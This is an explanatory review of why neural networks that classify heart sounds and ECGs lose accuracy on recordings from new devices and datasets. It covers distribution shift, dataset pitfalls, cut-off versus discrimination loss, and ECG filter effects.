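# Why neural networks trained on small, noisy biomedical signal datasets fail under new recording conditions

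## Heart signals, neural networks and what counts as a new recording condition

Neural networks that classify heart recordings as normal or abnormal often do well on recordings from the collection they were trained on and badly on recordings made elsewhere. Al Tawil, Bin Sheeha and Aburub (2026), in *An empirical comparison of deep CNN architectures for heart sound classification*, trained a network called VGG16 on a public collection of heart sounds and measured 91.9% accuracy on held-out recordings from that collection. The network separated normal from abnormal no better than chance on heart sounds from screening campaigns among Brazilian children.

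The two collections differed in their stethoscopes, rooms, patient ages and definitions of "abnormal". Of these, only the stethoscopes and rooms are part of the recording condition, which covers everything about how a signal was captured other than the patient's physiology, such as the device, its filter settings, the position of the sensor and the surroundings. Test data are in-distribution when they come from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution when they come from a different one. A new source nearly always brings different patients and labelling habits as well as different equipment, so it is hard to tell which of them made a network perform worse.

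### What an ECG and a PCG record

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. The standard clinical recording has twelve traces, called leads, computed from ten electrodes. Each beat appears as a small P wave when the upper chambers activate, a sharp QRS complex when the lower chambers activate, and a slower T wave when the lower chambers recover. The P and T waves lie mostly below about 10 Hz, while the steep edges of the QRS complex reach several tens of hertz. *Generative Deep Learning and Signal Processing for Data Augmentation* (Abbott, Marocchi and colleagues, 2024) gives 0.5 to 40 Hz as the common filter band, which removes slow baseline drift below it and interference above it. Diagnostic twelve-lead machines usually keep a wider band, from about 0.05 to 150 Hz.

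A phonocardiogram (PCG) records the sound of the heart's mechanical response to that electrical activity, using an electronic stethoscope or other microphone. The heart vibrates as its chambers contract, its valves open and close, and blood speeds up and slows down. The two dominant sounds are S1, which occurs when the mitral and tricuspid valves close at the start of contraction, and S2, which occurs when the aortic and pulmonic valves close at its end. Turbulent blood flow adds murmurs, which can indicate a leaking or narrowed valve but also occur in healthy hearts. *Classification of Heart Sound Recordings* (Liu, Springer and colleagues, 2016) lists four usual listening positions on the chest, each where one valve is easiest to hear.

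Abbott and colleagues place S1 between 10 and 140 Hz, with most energy at 25 to 45 Hz, and S2 between 10 and 200 Hz, with most energy at 55 to 75 Hz. Murmurs run from 25 to 400 Hz, and a few reach above 600 Hz with far less energy. Much of the evidence of valve disease is therefore fainter and higher in pitch than the heartbeat. A stethoscope that responds weakly above 200 Hz can reproduce the heartbeat convincingly but lose much of the murmur.

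### From the sensor to the network

A converter samples the sensor's voltage at regular intervals and can represent only frequencies below half the sampling rate. In *The CirCor DigiScope Dataset*, Oliveira, Renna and colleagues (2022) put the informative part of a PCG below 1 kHz, and most of its power below 500 Hz, so 2,000 to 4,000 samples a second are enough. Many collections use much higher rates because ordinary sound cards offer them, so anyone who combines collections has to resample first.

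Kutlu and Çolak (2026), in *Cross-Dataset Generalization in Phonocardiogram Murmur Classification*, describe a typical chain from there on:

1. Resample every recording to 2,000 Hz.
2. Keep only the band from 25 to 400 Hz.
3. Clip spikes, then rescale each recording to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one.
4. Cut it into five-second segments, each overlapping the next by half.

"Segmentation" often means finding where the four parts of each beat (S1, contraction, S2 and relaxation) begin and end, which is more demanding than this last step.

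The network then receives either the waveform or a spectrogram, an image of how the signal's energy is distributed across frequencies over time. To make a spectrogram, software slides a short window along the signal and computes the frequency content at each step. Al Tawil and colleagues used windows of 512 samples, about a quarter of a second, and moved them forward by half a window at a time. They grouped the frequencies into 64 bands on the mel scale, which approximates how people perceive differences in pitch, and took logarithms. The resulting image is 64 bands high and 128 steps wide and covers about 16 seconds.

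A convolutional network passes small filters over the waveform or image, passes the results through more layers of filters, and outputs a score for "abnormal". Training adjusts the numbers in those filters until the scores match the labels. VGG16 has 14.7 million of these adjustable numbers. Al Tawil and colleagues started with values learned on photographs and had 2,268 training recordings in their main split.

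Laboratories preprocess heart signals differently before feeding them to a network. *TopSeg* (2025), a method for locating S1 and S2, keeps only 20 to 200 Hz and samples at 600 Hz. This suits its purpose but would discard the upper half of the murmur range. Abbott and colleagues start their PCG band at 45 Hz, just above the region where they report S1 is strongest, and filter the ECG to 25–100 Hz, which barely overlaps the common band they cite. Some choices are simply carried over from earlier systems. *Strong Fused Performance Can Mask Branch Collapse in a Dual-View Heart-Sound Classifier* (2026) reuses one such system's mel filters on recordings that contain nothing above 1 kHz, although 69.6% of those filters lie entirely above that limit.

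### Scoring a classifier

The failure on the Brazilian recordings makes a good worked example, because some of its numbers look respectable. Al Tawil and colleagues tested VGG16 on 3,007 recordings, and the rates they report correspond to these counts:

| | Network output: abnormal | Network output: normal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murmur present | 581 (true positives, TP) | 35 (false negatives, FN) | 616 |
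| Murmur absent | 2,217 (false positives, FP) | 174 (true negatives, TN) | 2,391 |

Sensitivity, the share of abnormal recordings that the network flags, is TP / (TP + FN) = 581 / 616, or 94.3%. Specificity, the share of normal recordings that it does not flag, is TN / (TN + FP) = 174 / 2,391, or only 7.3%. The sensitivity is misleading on its own because the network flagged nearly every recording. Its precision, the share of flagged recordings that are abnormal, was 20.8%, and 20.5% of all recordings in the collection are abnormal, so a flag carried almost no information.

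VGG16's plain accuracy is 25.1%, against 79.5% for a rule that calls every recording normal. That rule is useless, but it scores well because most recordings are normal. Balanced accuracy, the mean of sensitivity and specificity, is 50% for the rule whatever the mix of cases, and 50.8% for VGG16. Some papers call this measure unweighted average recall. The official score of the 2016 competition described below is similar, but adjusts for recordings too noisy to judge.

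The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) uses all four cells at once:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for predictions unrelated to the labels. In the example, the numerator is 23,499 and the denominator is about 928,000, which gives 0.025.

These figures all depend on the cut-off above which a score counts as abnormal, but AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not. It is the probability that a random abnormal recording scores higher than a random normal one, and 0.5 is chance. AUROC therefore helps distinguish a wrong cut-off from a failure to rank the recordings. One of Kutlu and Çolak's networks flagged 0.4% of the abnormal recordings in a new dataset at the standard cut-off. With a cut-off chosen using that dataset's own labels, it caught 81.9% of them at a specificity of 98.5%. The network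 still ranked the recordings well, and only the cut-off was wrong. VGG16 had an AUROC of 0.54 on the Brazilian recordings, so no cut-off would have separated abnormal from normal recordings well.

### The collections that recur

Most PCG research relies on the PhysioNet/Computing in Cardiology (CinC) Challenge 2016, a competition whose organisers pooled recordings from research groups around the world and resampled them all to 2,000 Hz. Normal recordings come from healthy subjects, and abnormal ones from patients with a confirmed cardiac diagnosis, typically a valve defect or coronary artery disease. The public training set consists of six databases. Their recording counts come from *Transferring cross-corpus knowledge* (Koike, Qian and colleagues, 2021), and their patient numbers come from the organisers' paper, *Classification of Normal/Abnormal Heart Sound Recordings* (Clifford, Liu and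 colleagues).

| Database | Source | Patients | Normal | Abnormal | Share abnormal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| training-a | Massachusetts Institute of Technology | 121 | 117 | 292 | 71.4% |
| training-b | Aalborg University | 106 | 386 | 104 | 21.2% |
| training-c | Aristotle University of Thessaloniki | 31 | 7 | 24 | 77.4% |
| training-d | University of Haute Alsace | 38 | 27 | 28 | 50.9% |
| training-e | Dalian University of Technology | 356 | 1,958 | 183 | 8.5% |
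| training-f | Shiraz University | 112 | 80 | 34 | 29.8% |
| Total | | 764 | 2,575 | 665 | 20.5% |

Dalian supplies two thirds of all the recordings and three quarters of the normal ones, so a network can gain accuracy by recognising which database a recording came from. A random split also puts recordings from all six sources in both the training and test sets, which makes the test score in-distribution, however varied the collection looks. Only a test that leaves a whole database out of training measures how the network performs on unfamiliar equipment.

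Papers give different totals for this collection. The full public release has 3,240 recordings. The figure 3,126 covers databases a to e, before the organisers added f. Clifford and colleagues give 3,153 because they list 2,054 recordings for training-e, where the public release has 2,141. The download also includes a "validation" folder of 301 recordings that are copies of training files, so anyone who merges the folders and shuffles the recordings will test partly on training data.

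Separating patients between the training and test sets is harder. One person may have contributed up to six recordings, and *Strong Fused Performance Can Mask Branch Collapse in a Dual-View Heart-Sound Classifier* notes that the public release has no patient identifiers. Kutlu and Çolak report the same. Al Tawil and colleagues removed the copies and describe their split as patient-independent, but they probably couldn't have guaranteed that without identifiers. Their 91.9% may be partly inflated by test recordings from patients who were also in the training set.

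The Brazilian recordings come from the CirCor DigiScope dataset. Oliveira and colleagues collected 5,282 recordings from 1,568 patients, mostly children, during two screening campaigns in the state of Pernambuco. Han, Bondareva and colleagues report in *Listening to the Heart* that the campaigns used one stethoscope model, the Littmann 3200, at 4,000 Hz. An expert described each murmur by its timing, shape, pitch, grade and quality. The dataset has two sets of labels. One gives whether a murmur is present, absent or unknown, and the other gives whether the patient's clinical outcome was normal. Results on one set do not apply to the other. Many experiments use only the public portion, which covers 942 patients.

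ECG researchers have far more data. PTB-XL, which Wagner and colleagues published in 2020, holds about 21,800 twelve-lead ECGs of ten seconds each, from nearly 19,000 patients. The recordings date from 1989 to 1996 and come from one manufacturer's devices, so the recording conditions are rather uniform. The PhysioNet/CinC Challenge 2021 released 88,253 twelve-lead ECGs from several collections in China, Germany, Russia and the United States, with sampling rates from 257 to 1,000 Hz. PTB-XL makes up about a quarter of that release, so testing on it would not be external validation for a network trained on the whole release. External validation requires data from a source that had no part in the model's development.

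Collections of this size also make foundation models possible. A foundation model is a network pretrained on a very large collection of signals and then adapted to particular tasks. Pretraining usually needs no diagnoses. The network might fill in hidden stretches of a recording, or learn to match two altered copies of the same recording. It is then trained on the actual task with a smaller labelled set. Heart-sound datasets are small by this standard. *SS-DPPN* (2025), which its developers present as a foundation model for cardiac audio, draws on four public sources with fewer than ten thousand recordings in total, and one of those sources consists of 535 recordings from a clinical manikin.

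### Three ways for a new dataset to differ

It helps to write a recording as the heart's own activity passed through a recording process, plus noise:

x(t) = (h ∗ s)(t) + n(t)

Here s is the electrical or mechanical activity of the heart, and h is a filter that represents everything between the heart and the stored file, including the sensor, its position and the processing. The symbol ∗ is convolution, which replaces each sample with a weighted sum of samples around it. The noise n includes talking, breathing, stethoscope movement and gut sounds, all of which Liu and colleagues list for the 2016 recordings. In the frequency domain, the convolution becomes a multiplication, X(f) = H(f)S(f) + N(f). If a new stethoscope passes 300 Hz at a tenth of the old amplitude, every murmur is weakened by that factor at 300 Hz. Where noise is low, a log spectrogram shows this as a constant amount subtracted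 from the 300 Hz row at every moment, much as if the murmur itself were softer.

In *Towards Domain Invariant Heart Sound Abnormality Detection using Learnable Filterbanks*, Humayun, Ghaffarzadegan and colleagues (2019) built this idea into a network whose first layer has adjustable filters that use the same kind of weighted sum. The equation is still an approximation. It does not cover a signal that overloads the converter, and h depends on the patient as well as the equipment, since the chest wall also filters the sound.

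Let y be the label. Distribution shift is any difference between training and use in the joint distribution P(x, y), the probability of a given signal occurring with a given label. That distribution factors as P(y | x)P(x) or as P(x | y)P(y), and different factors can change.

**Covariate shift** is a change in the distribution of signals, P(x), while the probability of disease given a signal, P(y | x), stays the same. The usual cardiac example is a clinic switching to a different model of stethoscope, which changes h but not the patients. This example fits the definition less closely than textbooks suggest, because a new stethoscope can also change P(y | x). If it mutes murmurs, a quiet recording is more likely than before to come from a diseased heart.

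**Prevalence shift** is a change in how common the disease is, P(y), while diseased and healthy hearts each produce the same signals as before. At training-a's rate of disease, a classifier with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity would be right about 96% of the recordings it flagged as diseased. At training-e's lower rate, the same classifier would be right about 46% of them.

**Concept shift** is a change in P(y | x), so the same signal gets a different label. A recording from an adult with coronary artery disease and no audible murmur counts as abnormal in PhysioNet/CinC 2016 but would count as normal under CirCor's murmur labels. A recording from a healthy child with a harmless murmur would change from normal to abnormal.

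A difference in prevalence can hardly explain VGG16's failure, because 20.5% of the recordings were abnormal in both collections. Al Tawil and colleagues attribute the failure to differences in both signals and labels, but their experiment cannot separate the two. Changing datasets does not account for the whole drop in AUROC from 0.97 to 0.54, because VGG16 reached only 0.76 when they trained and tested it within CirCor.

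## How much accuracy is lost on another dataset

VGG16 failed on the Brazilian recordings in a test of one network and one pair of datasets. In October 2026, Kutlu and Çolak published a broader test of eleven kinds of classifier on two heart sound datasets not used in training. The loss of accuracy depended heavily on which dataset they tested and on whether they scored a network's ranking of the recordings or its classifications of them.

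### Eleven classifiers on two unfamiliar datasets

Kutlu and Çolak trained every classifier on CirCor alone, using 2,531 recordings from 753 patients. To get the internal scores, they divided the patients into five groups and tested on each group after training on the other four. They then ran the five trained copies of each network on the new datasets and averaged the outputs, without using any of the new labels for training or model selection.

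The first new dataset was the PhysioNet/CinC 2016 collection of six databases, mostly of adults, which Kutlu and Çolak call heterogeneous. The second, which they call homogeneous, is a set that Yaseen, Son and Kwon (2018) introduced in *Classification of Heart Sound Signal Using Multiple Features*. It has 1,000 clips, with 200 of normal hearts and 200 for each of four valve disorders.

Nine of the classifiers were deep networks, with these AUROCs:

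| Network | CirCor (internal) | PhysioNet/CinC 2016 | Yaseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1D-CNN | 0.832 | 0.513 | 0.891 |
| 2D-CNN | 0.830 | 0.667 | 0.255 |
| ResNet1D | 0.823 | 0.579 | 0.852 |
| CNN-BiLSTM | 0.903 | 0.727 | 0.806 |
| Hybrid-MLP | 0.889 | 0.508 | 0.882 |
| Hybrid-KAN | 0.900 | 0.571 | 0.909 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.862 | 0.738 | 0.485 |
| MaxViT | 0.865 | 0.729 | 0.821 |
| PCG-MambaConformer | 0.862 | 0.601 | 0.985 |

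Internal scores did not reliably predict external ones. EfficientNet-B0, an image network applied to spectrograms, and PCG-MambaConformer, Kutlu and Çolak's own design, both scored 0.862 on CirCor. But EfficientNet-B0 did best of all the models on PhysioNet/CinC 2016 and no better than chance on Yaseen, where PCG-MambaConformer was nearly perfect. Larger size also gave no measurable advantage on PhysioNet/CinC 2016, where the results of MaxViT, which has about 30 million parameters, and CNN-BiLSTM, which has about one million, were statistically indistinguishable.

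The other two classifiers, a support vector machine and a random forest, used 63 hand-designed measurements of each sound. Their AUROCs were 0.670 and 0.690 on CirCor but only 0.305 and 0.324 on PhysioNet/CinC 2016. An AUROC that far below 0.5 means the classifiers tended to give normal recordings higher abnormality scores than abnormal ones. Some property of the sound was associated with abnormality among the Brazilian children but with normality in the other collection. Flipping the support vector machine's output would give an AUROC of 0.695, higher than six of the nine networks, but nobody could have known to do so without labels from the new data.

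### Lost discrimination and misplaced cut-offs

Suppose a new stethoscope halves every score the network gives. The recordings keep the same ranking, so halving the cut-off fully restores the old performance. But if the new conditions make the scores of normal and abnormal recordings overlap more, the network has lost discrimination, and no cut-off can restore the old performance.

To tell them apart, Kutlu and Çolak scored each network at three cut-offs. The first was the standard 0.5. The second maximised Youden's J (sensitivity + specificity − 1) on CirCor. The third, the "oracle", maximised J on the new dataset using that dataset's own labels. Balanced accuracy equals (J + 1) / 2, so the same cut-off maximises both. The oracle therefore gives the best balanced accuracy that any single cut-off could achieve on the new dataset, but a clinic would need labelled recordings to find it.

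With BA for balanced accuracy, t for the cut-off in use and t* for the oracle, the loss on a new dataset splits into two parts:

BA(internal) − BA(new, t) = [BA(internal) − BA(new, t*)] + [BA(new, t*) − BA(new, t)]

The first bracket is lost discrimination, and the second is the loss from a misplaced cut-off. Hybrid-MLP, which combines waveform and spectrogram inputs, had an internal balanced accuracy of 0.783 and lost accuracy for a different reason on each of two datasets. On Yaseen, it fell to 0.502 at the standard cut-off but reached 0.902 at the oracle cut-off, so the misplaced cut-off accounts for the entire loss. On PhysioNet/CinC 2016, it fell to 0.517 and reached only 0.536 at the oracle cut-off, so lost discrimination accounts for 0.247 of the 0.266 loss.

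Balanced accuracies for five of the networks show how consistently the two datasets differed:

| Network | CinC 2016, at 0.5 | CinC 2016, CirCor cut-off | CinC 2016, oracle | Yaseen, at 0.5 | Yaseen, CirCor cut-off | Yaseen, oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid-MLP | 0.517 | 0.503 | 0.536 | 0.502 | 0.502 | 0.902 |
| CNN-BiLSTM | 0.640 | 0.639 | 0.674 | 0.736 | 0.729 | 0.789 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.662 | 0.664 | 0.679 | 0.493 | 0.499 | 0.539 |
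| MaxViT | 0.620 | 0.660 | 0.682 | 0.538 | 0.508 | 0.785 |
| PCG-MambaConformer | 0.565 | 0.571 | 0.574 | 0.856 | 0.922 | 0.967 |

Across all nine networks, the oracle added an average of 0.022 on PhysioNet/CinC 2016 and 0.183 on Yaseen. The cut-off chosen on CirCor recovered little of that gain. With that cut-off, only PCG-MambaConformer had both a sensitivity and a specificity of at least 0.70 on Yaseen (0.863 and 0.980). A misplaced cut-off is easy to correct in principle, but doing so usually requires labelled recordings from the new site.

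Kutlu and Çolak conclude that the failure on PhysioNet/CinC 2016 comes from poor discrimination. That holds for the pooled collection, but their oracle applies one cut-off to all six databases. If each database's equipment shifts the scores by a different amount, a network could rank recordings well within every database and still have a poor pooled AUROC. In the oracle analysis, the need for a different cut-off in each database would then appear as lost discrimination.

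They also found signs that PCG-MambaConformer had kept useful information. A simple linear classifier, fitted to the network's internal features with PhysioNet/CinC 2016's own labels, reached an AUROC of 0.925, against 0.601 for the network itself. They infer that the network's boundary between normal and abnormal was in the wrong place for the new data. However, the share of abnormal recordings differs so much between the six databases that scoring each recording only by its database's share gives an AUROC of 0.79. The linear classifier may therefore have reached 0.925 partly by detecting which database a recording came from, which makes the result weaker evidence that the network had kept information about disease.

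### Where the Yaseen recordings came from

The Yaseen clips come from teaching books and CDs and from 48 websites. Yaseen, Son and Kwon discarded files with extreme noise, converted the rest to a single channel at 8,000 Hz and trimmed each one to three heartbeats. Kutlu and Çolak describe the clips in their methods section as recorded under a consistent protocol, but in their discussion they acknowledge the online and textbook sources and warn against reading the result as clinical validation.

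Teachers choose recordings with murmurs that are easy to hear, so the 0.985 mostly measures performance on clear examples. It is higher than the network's internal score of 0.862, which suggests that the Yaseen set is easier than ordinary screening recordings. The labels also suit a network trained on murmurs, since all four disorders in the set are valve lesions that typically produce murmurs or clicks.

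The published 95% confidence interval around 0.985, from 0.977 to 0.992, is probably too narrow because it treats the 1,000 clips as independent. They come from a few dozen sources, and several may well share a patient or an original recording. The five copies of PCG-MambaConformer also varied widely before averaging, from 0.825 to 0.991. The clips' short length could also have shifted the scores and contributed to the misplaced cut-offs, although no experiment tested this. A clip of three heartbeats lasts about 2.4 seconds at 75 beats a minute, so software would have to pad or repeat it to fill the networks' five-second input segments.

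Even among these clear examples, results varied by disease. CNN-BiLSTM detected 92.5% of the clips with aortic stenosis (a narrowed aortic valve) and 73.5% of those with mitral regurgitation (a leaking mitral valve). It detected only 17.0% of those with mitral stenosis and 5.5% of those with mitral valve prolapse, in which the valve bulges backwards and often clicks. The AUROC for mitral stenosis was 0.780, so a better cut-off would have helped, but for prolapse it was 0.518, which is about chance.

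PCG-MambaConformer has four branches that process different representations of the sound, and Kutlu and Çolak credit this combination for the network's balanced decisions on Yaseen. When used alone, two of the branches flagged every clip, and a third flagged none despite an AUROC of 0.969. The fourth, a convolutional network on the raw waveform, weakens their explanation because its balanced accuracy alone was 0.905, higher than the full network's 0.856. It had a sensitivity of 0.830 and a specificity of 0.980 at the standard cut-off, though its AUROC was slightly lower than the full network's.

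### Adaptation, ensembles and uncertainty estimates

Kutlu and Çolak then tried to reduce the loss of accuracy with adversarial domain adaptation, which uses unlabelled recordings from the new dataset. During training, an extra component learns to identify which dataset a recording came from, while the main network learns features that make this difficult. The method raised CNN-BiLSTM's AUROC on Yaseen from 0.806 to 0.916 but lowered it on PhysioNet/CinC 2016 from 0.727 to 0.675. They suggest that matching features to a mixture of six sources is harmful because the mixture has no single recording condition to match. This explanation is plausible but not established, because the evidence comes from one network and two target datasets.

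Averaging different networks did not help either. On Yaseen, averaging all nine scored 0.959 and averaging only CNN-BiLSTM and PCG-MambaConformer scored 0.969, both below PCG-MambaConformer alone. On PhysioNet/CinC 2016, where PCG-MambaConformer was the weaker of the two, the pair scored 0.697, below CNN-BiLSTM alone.

A network that could detect unfamiliar recordings could at least leave them unclassified. Kutlu and Çolak compared four ways of estimating uncertainty, with CirCor as the familiar data and PhysioNet/CinC 2016 as the unfamiliar data. Evidential learning, in which the network outputs a measure of the evidence for each class, was best at choosing which cases to set aside within CirCor. However, its average uncertainty was slightly lower on the unfamiliar data, though the difference was within the variation between folds. Uncertainty was higher on the unfamiliar data with the other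 three methods, which were two kinds of ensemble and a method that repeats each prediction with parts of the network randomly switched off. A hospital that chose a method by internal performance alone would therefore have picked the only one whose uncertainty did not rise on unfamiliar data.

They also reversed the test by retraining CNN-BiLSTM and PCG-MambaConformer on PhysioNet/CinC 2016. The retrained networks scored 0.677 and 0.612 on CirCor, close to the 0.727 and 0.601 they had scored when trained on CirCor and tested on PhysioNet/CinC 2016. Training on recordings from children therefore cannot fully explain the original failure. The retrained networks also scored 0.926 and 0.942 on Yaseen, which fits the view that the Yaseen clips are easy whatever the training data.

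Removing a small number of ambiguous recordings from the training set had a larger effect than most of these methods. The original set included 131 recordings, 5.2% of the total, for which the expert could not say whether there was a murmur, and Kutlu and Çolak had counted them as abnormal. When they removed these recordings and retrained, CNN-BiLSTM's internal AUROC rose from 0.903 to 0.965, but its AUROC fell from 0.727 to 0.662 on PhysioNet/CinC 2016 and from 0.806 to 0.483 on Yaseen. PCG-MambaConformer also improved internally and got worse on both external sets. Kutlu and Çolak think that ambiguous recordings make a network more robust. The size of these changes also suggests that any single external score depends a good deal on details of training.

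### Atrial fibrillation on unfamiliar ECGs

The best-studied ECG counterpart is atrial fibrillation, in which the heart's upper chambers quiver instead of contracting. The P wave disappears and the intervals between beats become irregular. Seo, Oh and colleagues (2021) measured the loss of accuracy in detecting it in *ECG data dependency for atrial fibrillation detection based on residual networks*. At the time, most researchers tested their detectors only on the database they had trained on.

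The researchers used three public databases of two-channel recordings: LTAFDB (84 recordings of about a day each), AFDB (25 ten-hour recordings) and MITDB (48 half-hour recordings). They resampled the recordings to 128 Hz, normalised them and cut them into ten-second segments, keeping training and test patients separate. They trained residual networks of 18, 34, 50 and 152 layers on each database. A residual network adds the input of each block of layers to its output, which makes very deep networks trainable. The ranges below cover the accuracies of all four depths.

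| Trained on | Tested on LTAFDB | Tested on AFDB | Tested on MITDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTAFDB | 98.5–99.0% | 92.0–92.2% | 81.1–84.7% |
| AFDB | 83.9–85.0% | 99.2–99.4% | 78.1–86.7% |
| MITDB | 63.7–74.5% | 64.4–71.0% | 99.6–99.9% |

Every network lost accuracy on every database other than the one it was trained on, and adding layers did not prevent the loss. Accuracy fell even between AFDB and MITDB, which both come from the same Boston hospital. About 89% of MITDB's segments are normal, so a rule that never reports atrial fibrillation would be more accurate on it than every network trained on another database.

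The 50-layer network trained on AFDB missed 33.1% of the atrial fibrillation in LTAFDB and raised false alarms on 21.3% of the normal segments in MITDB, so the same cut-off was too high for LTAFDB and too low for MITDB. Its AUROC on MITDB was still 0.919, so much of the problem there was the cut-off. The network trained on MITDB lost nearly all discrimination on AFDB, with an AUROC of 0.530, and missed 76.9% of the atrial fibrillation.

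Seo and colleagues point out that training on LTAFDB, the largest database, led to the smallest losses. They suggest that more data and a better balance of classes reduce the problem, though their three databases differ in many ways besides size.

Recent results for atrial fibrillation are much better. In *A Fast and Generalizable Deep Neural Network*, Mishra, Adam and colleagues (2026) trained a network on 67,432 twelve-lead ECGs from one collection and tested it unchanged on six others, with about 1.26 million recordings and segments in all. AUROC ranged from 0.960 to 0.999. They held out no test set from the training collection, so they could not measure the loss directly, but it was at most 0.04 because AUROC cannot exceed 1. Three much smaller networks trained on the same data did about as well, which again suggests that architecture matters little here. *Bit-Identical Medical Deep Learning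 via Structured Orthogonal Initialization* (2026) also reports AUROCs above 0.93 on three outside databases after training on PTB-XL.

Misplaced cut-offs remain common. In *Enhancing ECG Classification Generalization Through Unified Multi-Dataset Training*, Kim and Shin (2026) tested a network trained on a single dataset against a Chinese collection, CPSC 2018, and accuracy was only 69.4%. The area under the precision–recall curve, which depends on ranking and not on any one cut-off, was 97.4%, against about 51% for chance in that collection. Mishra and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.995 on MITDB, but the best cut-off was 0.975 instead of 0.5. Keeping 0.5 lowered F1, a score that combines precision and sensitivity, by 0.258.

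Their results on CODE-15, a Brazilian collection, show that the best cut-off also depends on the measure. The network detected only 58.3% of atrial fibrillation there, at a specificity of 99.3%, but the best cut-off for F1 would have raised F1 by just 0.006. Only 2% of the recordings show atrial fibrillation, so a lower cut-off finds more cases but adds enough false alarms to cancel the benefit to F1. Balanced accuracy gives less weight to those false alarms and would probably favour a much lower cut-off.

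Atrial fibrillation detection may transfer well because changing the filter or electrode distorts irregular timing less than it distorts a faint murmur. Other ECG tasks can be harder to transfer. *DeepArrhythmia* (2026) tested classifiers of several heart rhythms across databases and scored them by micro-F1, which pools the successes and errors for all classes. On unfamiliar databases, a plain residual network averaged 0.459, while a support vector machine using hand-designed features averaged 0.811. However, hand-designed features failed badly in Kutlu and Çolak's test, so they do not reliably prevent a loss of accuracy on new data.

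### Several things change at once

The gap between a network's internal and external scores may not all come from the change of dataset. Al Tawil and colleagues found that several networks reached 100% accuracy when duplicate recordings stayed in the data. Duplicates inflate such a score, so some of the drop from it would reflect that inflation. Kutlu and Çolak averaged all of a patient's recordings for their internal scores, but the external datasets lack patient identifiers, so they had to score each recording separately. Averaging usually improves scores, so this difference in method probably widened the apparent gap.

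The external score may also be low because the new dataset is difficult for any network. Giordano, Costa and colleagues examined this in *Quantifying Domain Shift in 3D-CNNs for Heart-Sound-Based Pulmonary Hypertension Detection*, a study of high blood pressure in the arteries of the lungs. Their network, trained on a dataset of 42 patients, had an AUROC of 0.89 within that dataset and 0.66 on a second dataset of 93. The same design scored only 0.48 when trained and tested within the second dataset, so the drop of 0.23 may not all be transfer loss. The second dataset was recorded with a different stethoscope, for 30 seconds instead of five minutes, from patients who were not sedated. Its diagnoses used a lower pressure threshold and, for most patients, relied on ultrasound. The experiment cannot show how much each difference contributed.

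Labelling errors in a new dataset can be mistaken for errors by the network. Mishra and colleagues found that one Chinese database, Ningbo, labelled 7,615 ECGs as atrial flutter and none as atrial fibrillation, a related but less regular rhythm. This is implausible because fibrillation is more common than flutter. Their network gave these recordings a median fibrillation score of 0.992, although it gave low scores to flutter recordings in two other databases. Under the original labels, the Ningbo recordings accounted for 88.4% of the network's false positives on the PhysioNet/CinC 2021 collection. Many of these false positives were probably correct detections of fibrillation, and the team excluded the doubtful recordings from its main results.

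Kutlu and Çolak's main comparison uses the same two collections as the VGG16 test, so it also cannot separate the effects of equipment and noise from those of patients and labels. To measure how much of the loss comes from the stethoscope, researchers would need recordings of the same hearts made with different devices.

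## How recording devices and signal processing change the input

Each step between the body and the stored file changes a signal differently, and software can reverse only some of the changes. Knowing these steps makes it easier to interpret recordings of the same hearts made on different devices. Researchers have made such recordings several times for ECG and less often for heart sounds.

### Electrodes, placement and sampling rate

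For a hospital ECG, staff attach gel electrodes at standard positions on a patient who is lying still. A smartwatch has two dry contacts, one against the wrist and one that the wearer touches with a finger of the other hand. Both setups can record lead I, the voltage difference between the two arms, but dry contacts shift more easily and pick up more interference.

Each lead measures the heart's activity along a different direction, so electrode position determines the size of each wave and whether it points up or down. For example, swapping the two arm electrodes turns lead I upside down. Posture can also affect the signal: *HEART-Watch* (2025), which describes a dataset recorded with a Google Pixel Watch and a chest ECG, reports that QRS complexes on the chest ECG became harder to identify when participants rounded their shoulders while touching the watch. The paper suggests that the heart's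 orientation in the chest may have changed.

The sampling rate determines how many samples represent each heartbeat. Unless a 250 Hz recording is resampled, a network trained at 500 Hz will process a heart rate of 60 beats per minute as though it were 120. Resampling corrects the timing but cannot restore frequencies that the original recording did not capture.

The detail lost at lower sampling rates often matters little. *Exploring Best Practices for ECG Pre-Processing in Machine Learning* (2023) compared sampling rates from 50 to 500 Hz and found an effect on 10 of 20 diagnoses but no important effect on the overall score. *Position-wise comparison of handheld 6-lead ECG versus the standard 12-lead ECG* compared a 250 Hz handheld device with a 500 Hz hospital machine and found that the lower rate had no significant effect on the measurements. Trained staff supervised those recordings,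 however, so they were probably cleaner than recordings made at home.

### How a filter moves the ST segment

The ST segment is the part of an ECG between the QRS complex and the T wave. It normally lies close to the level of the trace before the beat, and doctors treat a shift of about 1 mm on standard ECG paper (0.1 mV) as a possible sign of a heart attack. A high-pass filter, which removes slow drift, can create such a shift in a healthy person's ECG.

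A simple high-pass filter works by subtracting a running average of the recent signal. A tall R wave pulls that average up, so the filter subtracts too much just afterwards and the ST segment sinks. For a first-order filter with cut-off frequency f_c, the shift is approximately

ST shift ≈ −A / τ, where τ = 1 / (2πf_c)

and A is the net area of the QRS complex. A triangular QRS complex 1 mV tall and 80 milliseconds wide has an area of 0.04 mV·s. With a cut-off of 0.5 Hz, τ is 0.32 seconds and the ST segment sinks by roughly 0.12 mV, or 1.2 mm. A cut-off of 0.05 Hz reduces the shift to about a tenth of that.

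*High-Bandpass Filters in Electrocardiography* reports abnormal ST shifts with a 0.5 Hz high-pass filter in 42 patients, 93% of those tested. In the worst-affected traces, the J point, where the QRS complex ends and the ST segment begins, moved by 1.5 to 9 mm, averaging 3 mm. As the formula predicts, the ST segment mostly sank in leads dominated by an upward R wave and rose in leads dominated by a downward S wave. Some of the largest shifts occurred in patients with wide QRS complexes.

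The ST segment shifts appeared only when the machine printed in real time. A zero-phase filter runs forwards and then backwards over a stored recording, which spreads the error evenly before and after the QRS complex and keeps the ST segment level with the preceding baseline. According to *Comparison of Motion Artefact Reduction Methods*, the American Heart Association recommended a cut-off of 0.05 Hz for routine filters in 1990 but allowed up to 0.67 Hz for zero-phase digital filters. Two datasets that both list a 0.5 Hz cut-off can therefore contain different ST segments.

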